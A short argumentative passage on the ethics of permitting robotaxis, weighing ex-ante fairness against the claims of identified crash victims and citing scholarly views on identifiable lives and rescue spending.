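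Allowing robotaxis was fair to everyone in advance because nobody knew who would die in a crash. After a crash, the victim's family knows who died, though they may still not know whether the victim would have died with human drivers on the road. However fair the policy was, they have a funeral to pay for and need to know why the car failed to stop. A city can keep the robotaxis and also require the company to compensate the family, release its data and fix the fault.

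Scholars disagree about whether known victims should receive special treatment. Jenni and Loewenstein cite Allan Gibbard's argument that it is immoral not to act when identifiable lives can be saved, while MacLean argues that spending so much on rescues makes no sense as a way to reduce risk. Gibbard's argument supports digging a child out of a well whatever the cost. It gives much less support to banning a safer machine after a fatal crash, because the ban can't bring back the person who died and would put living people at risk.
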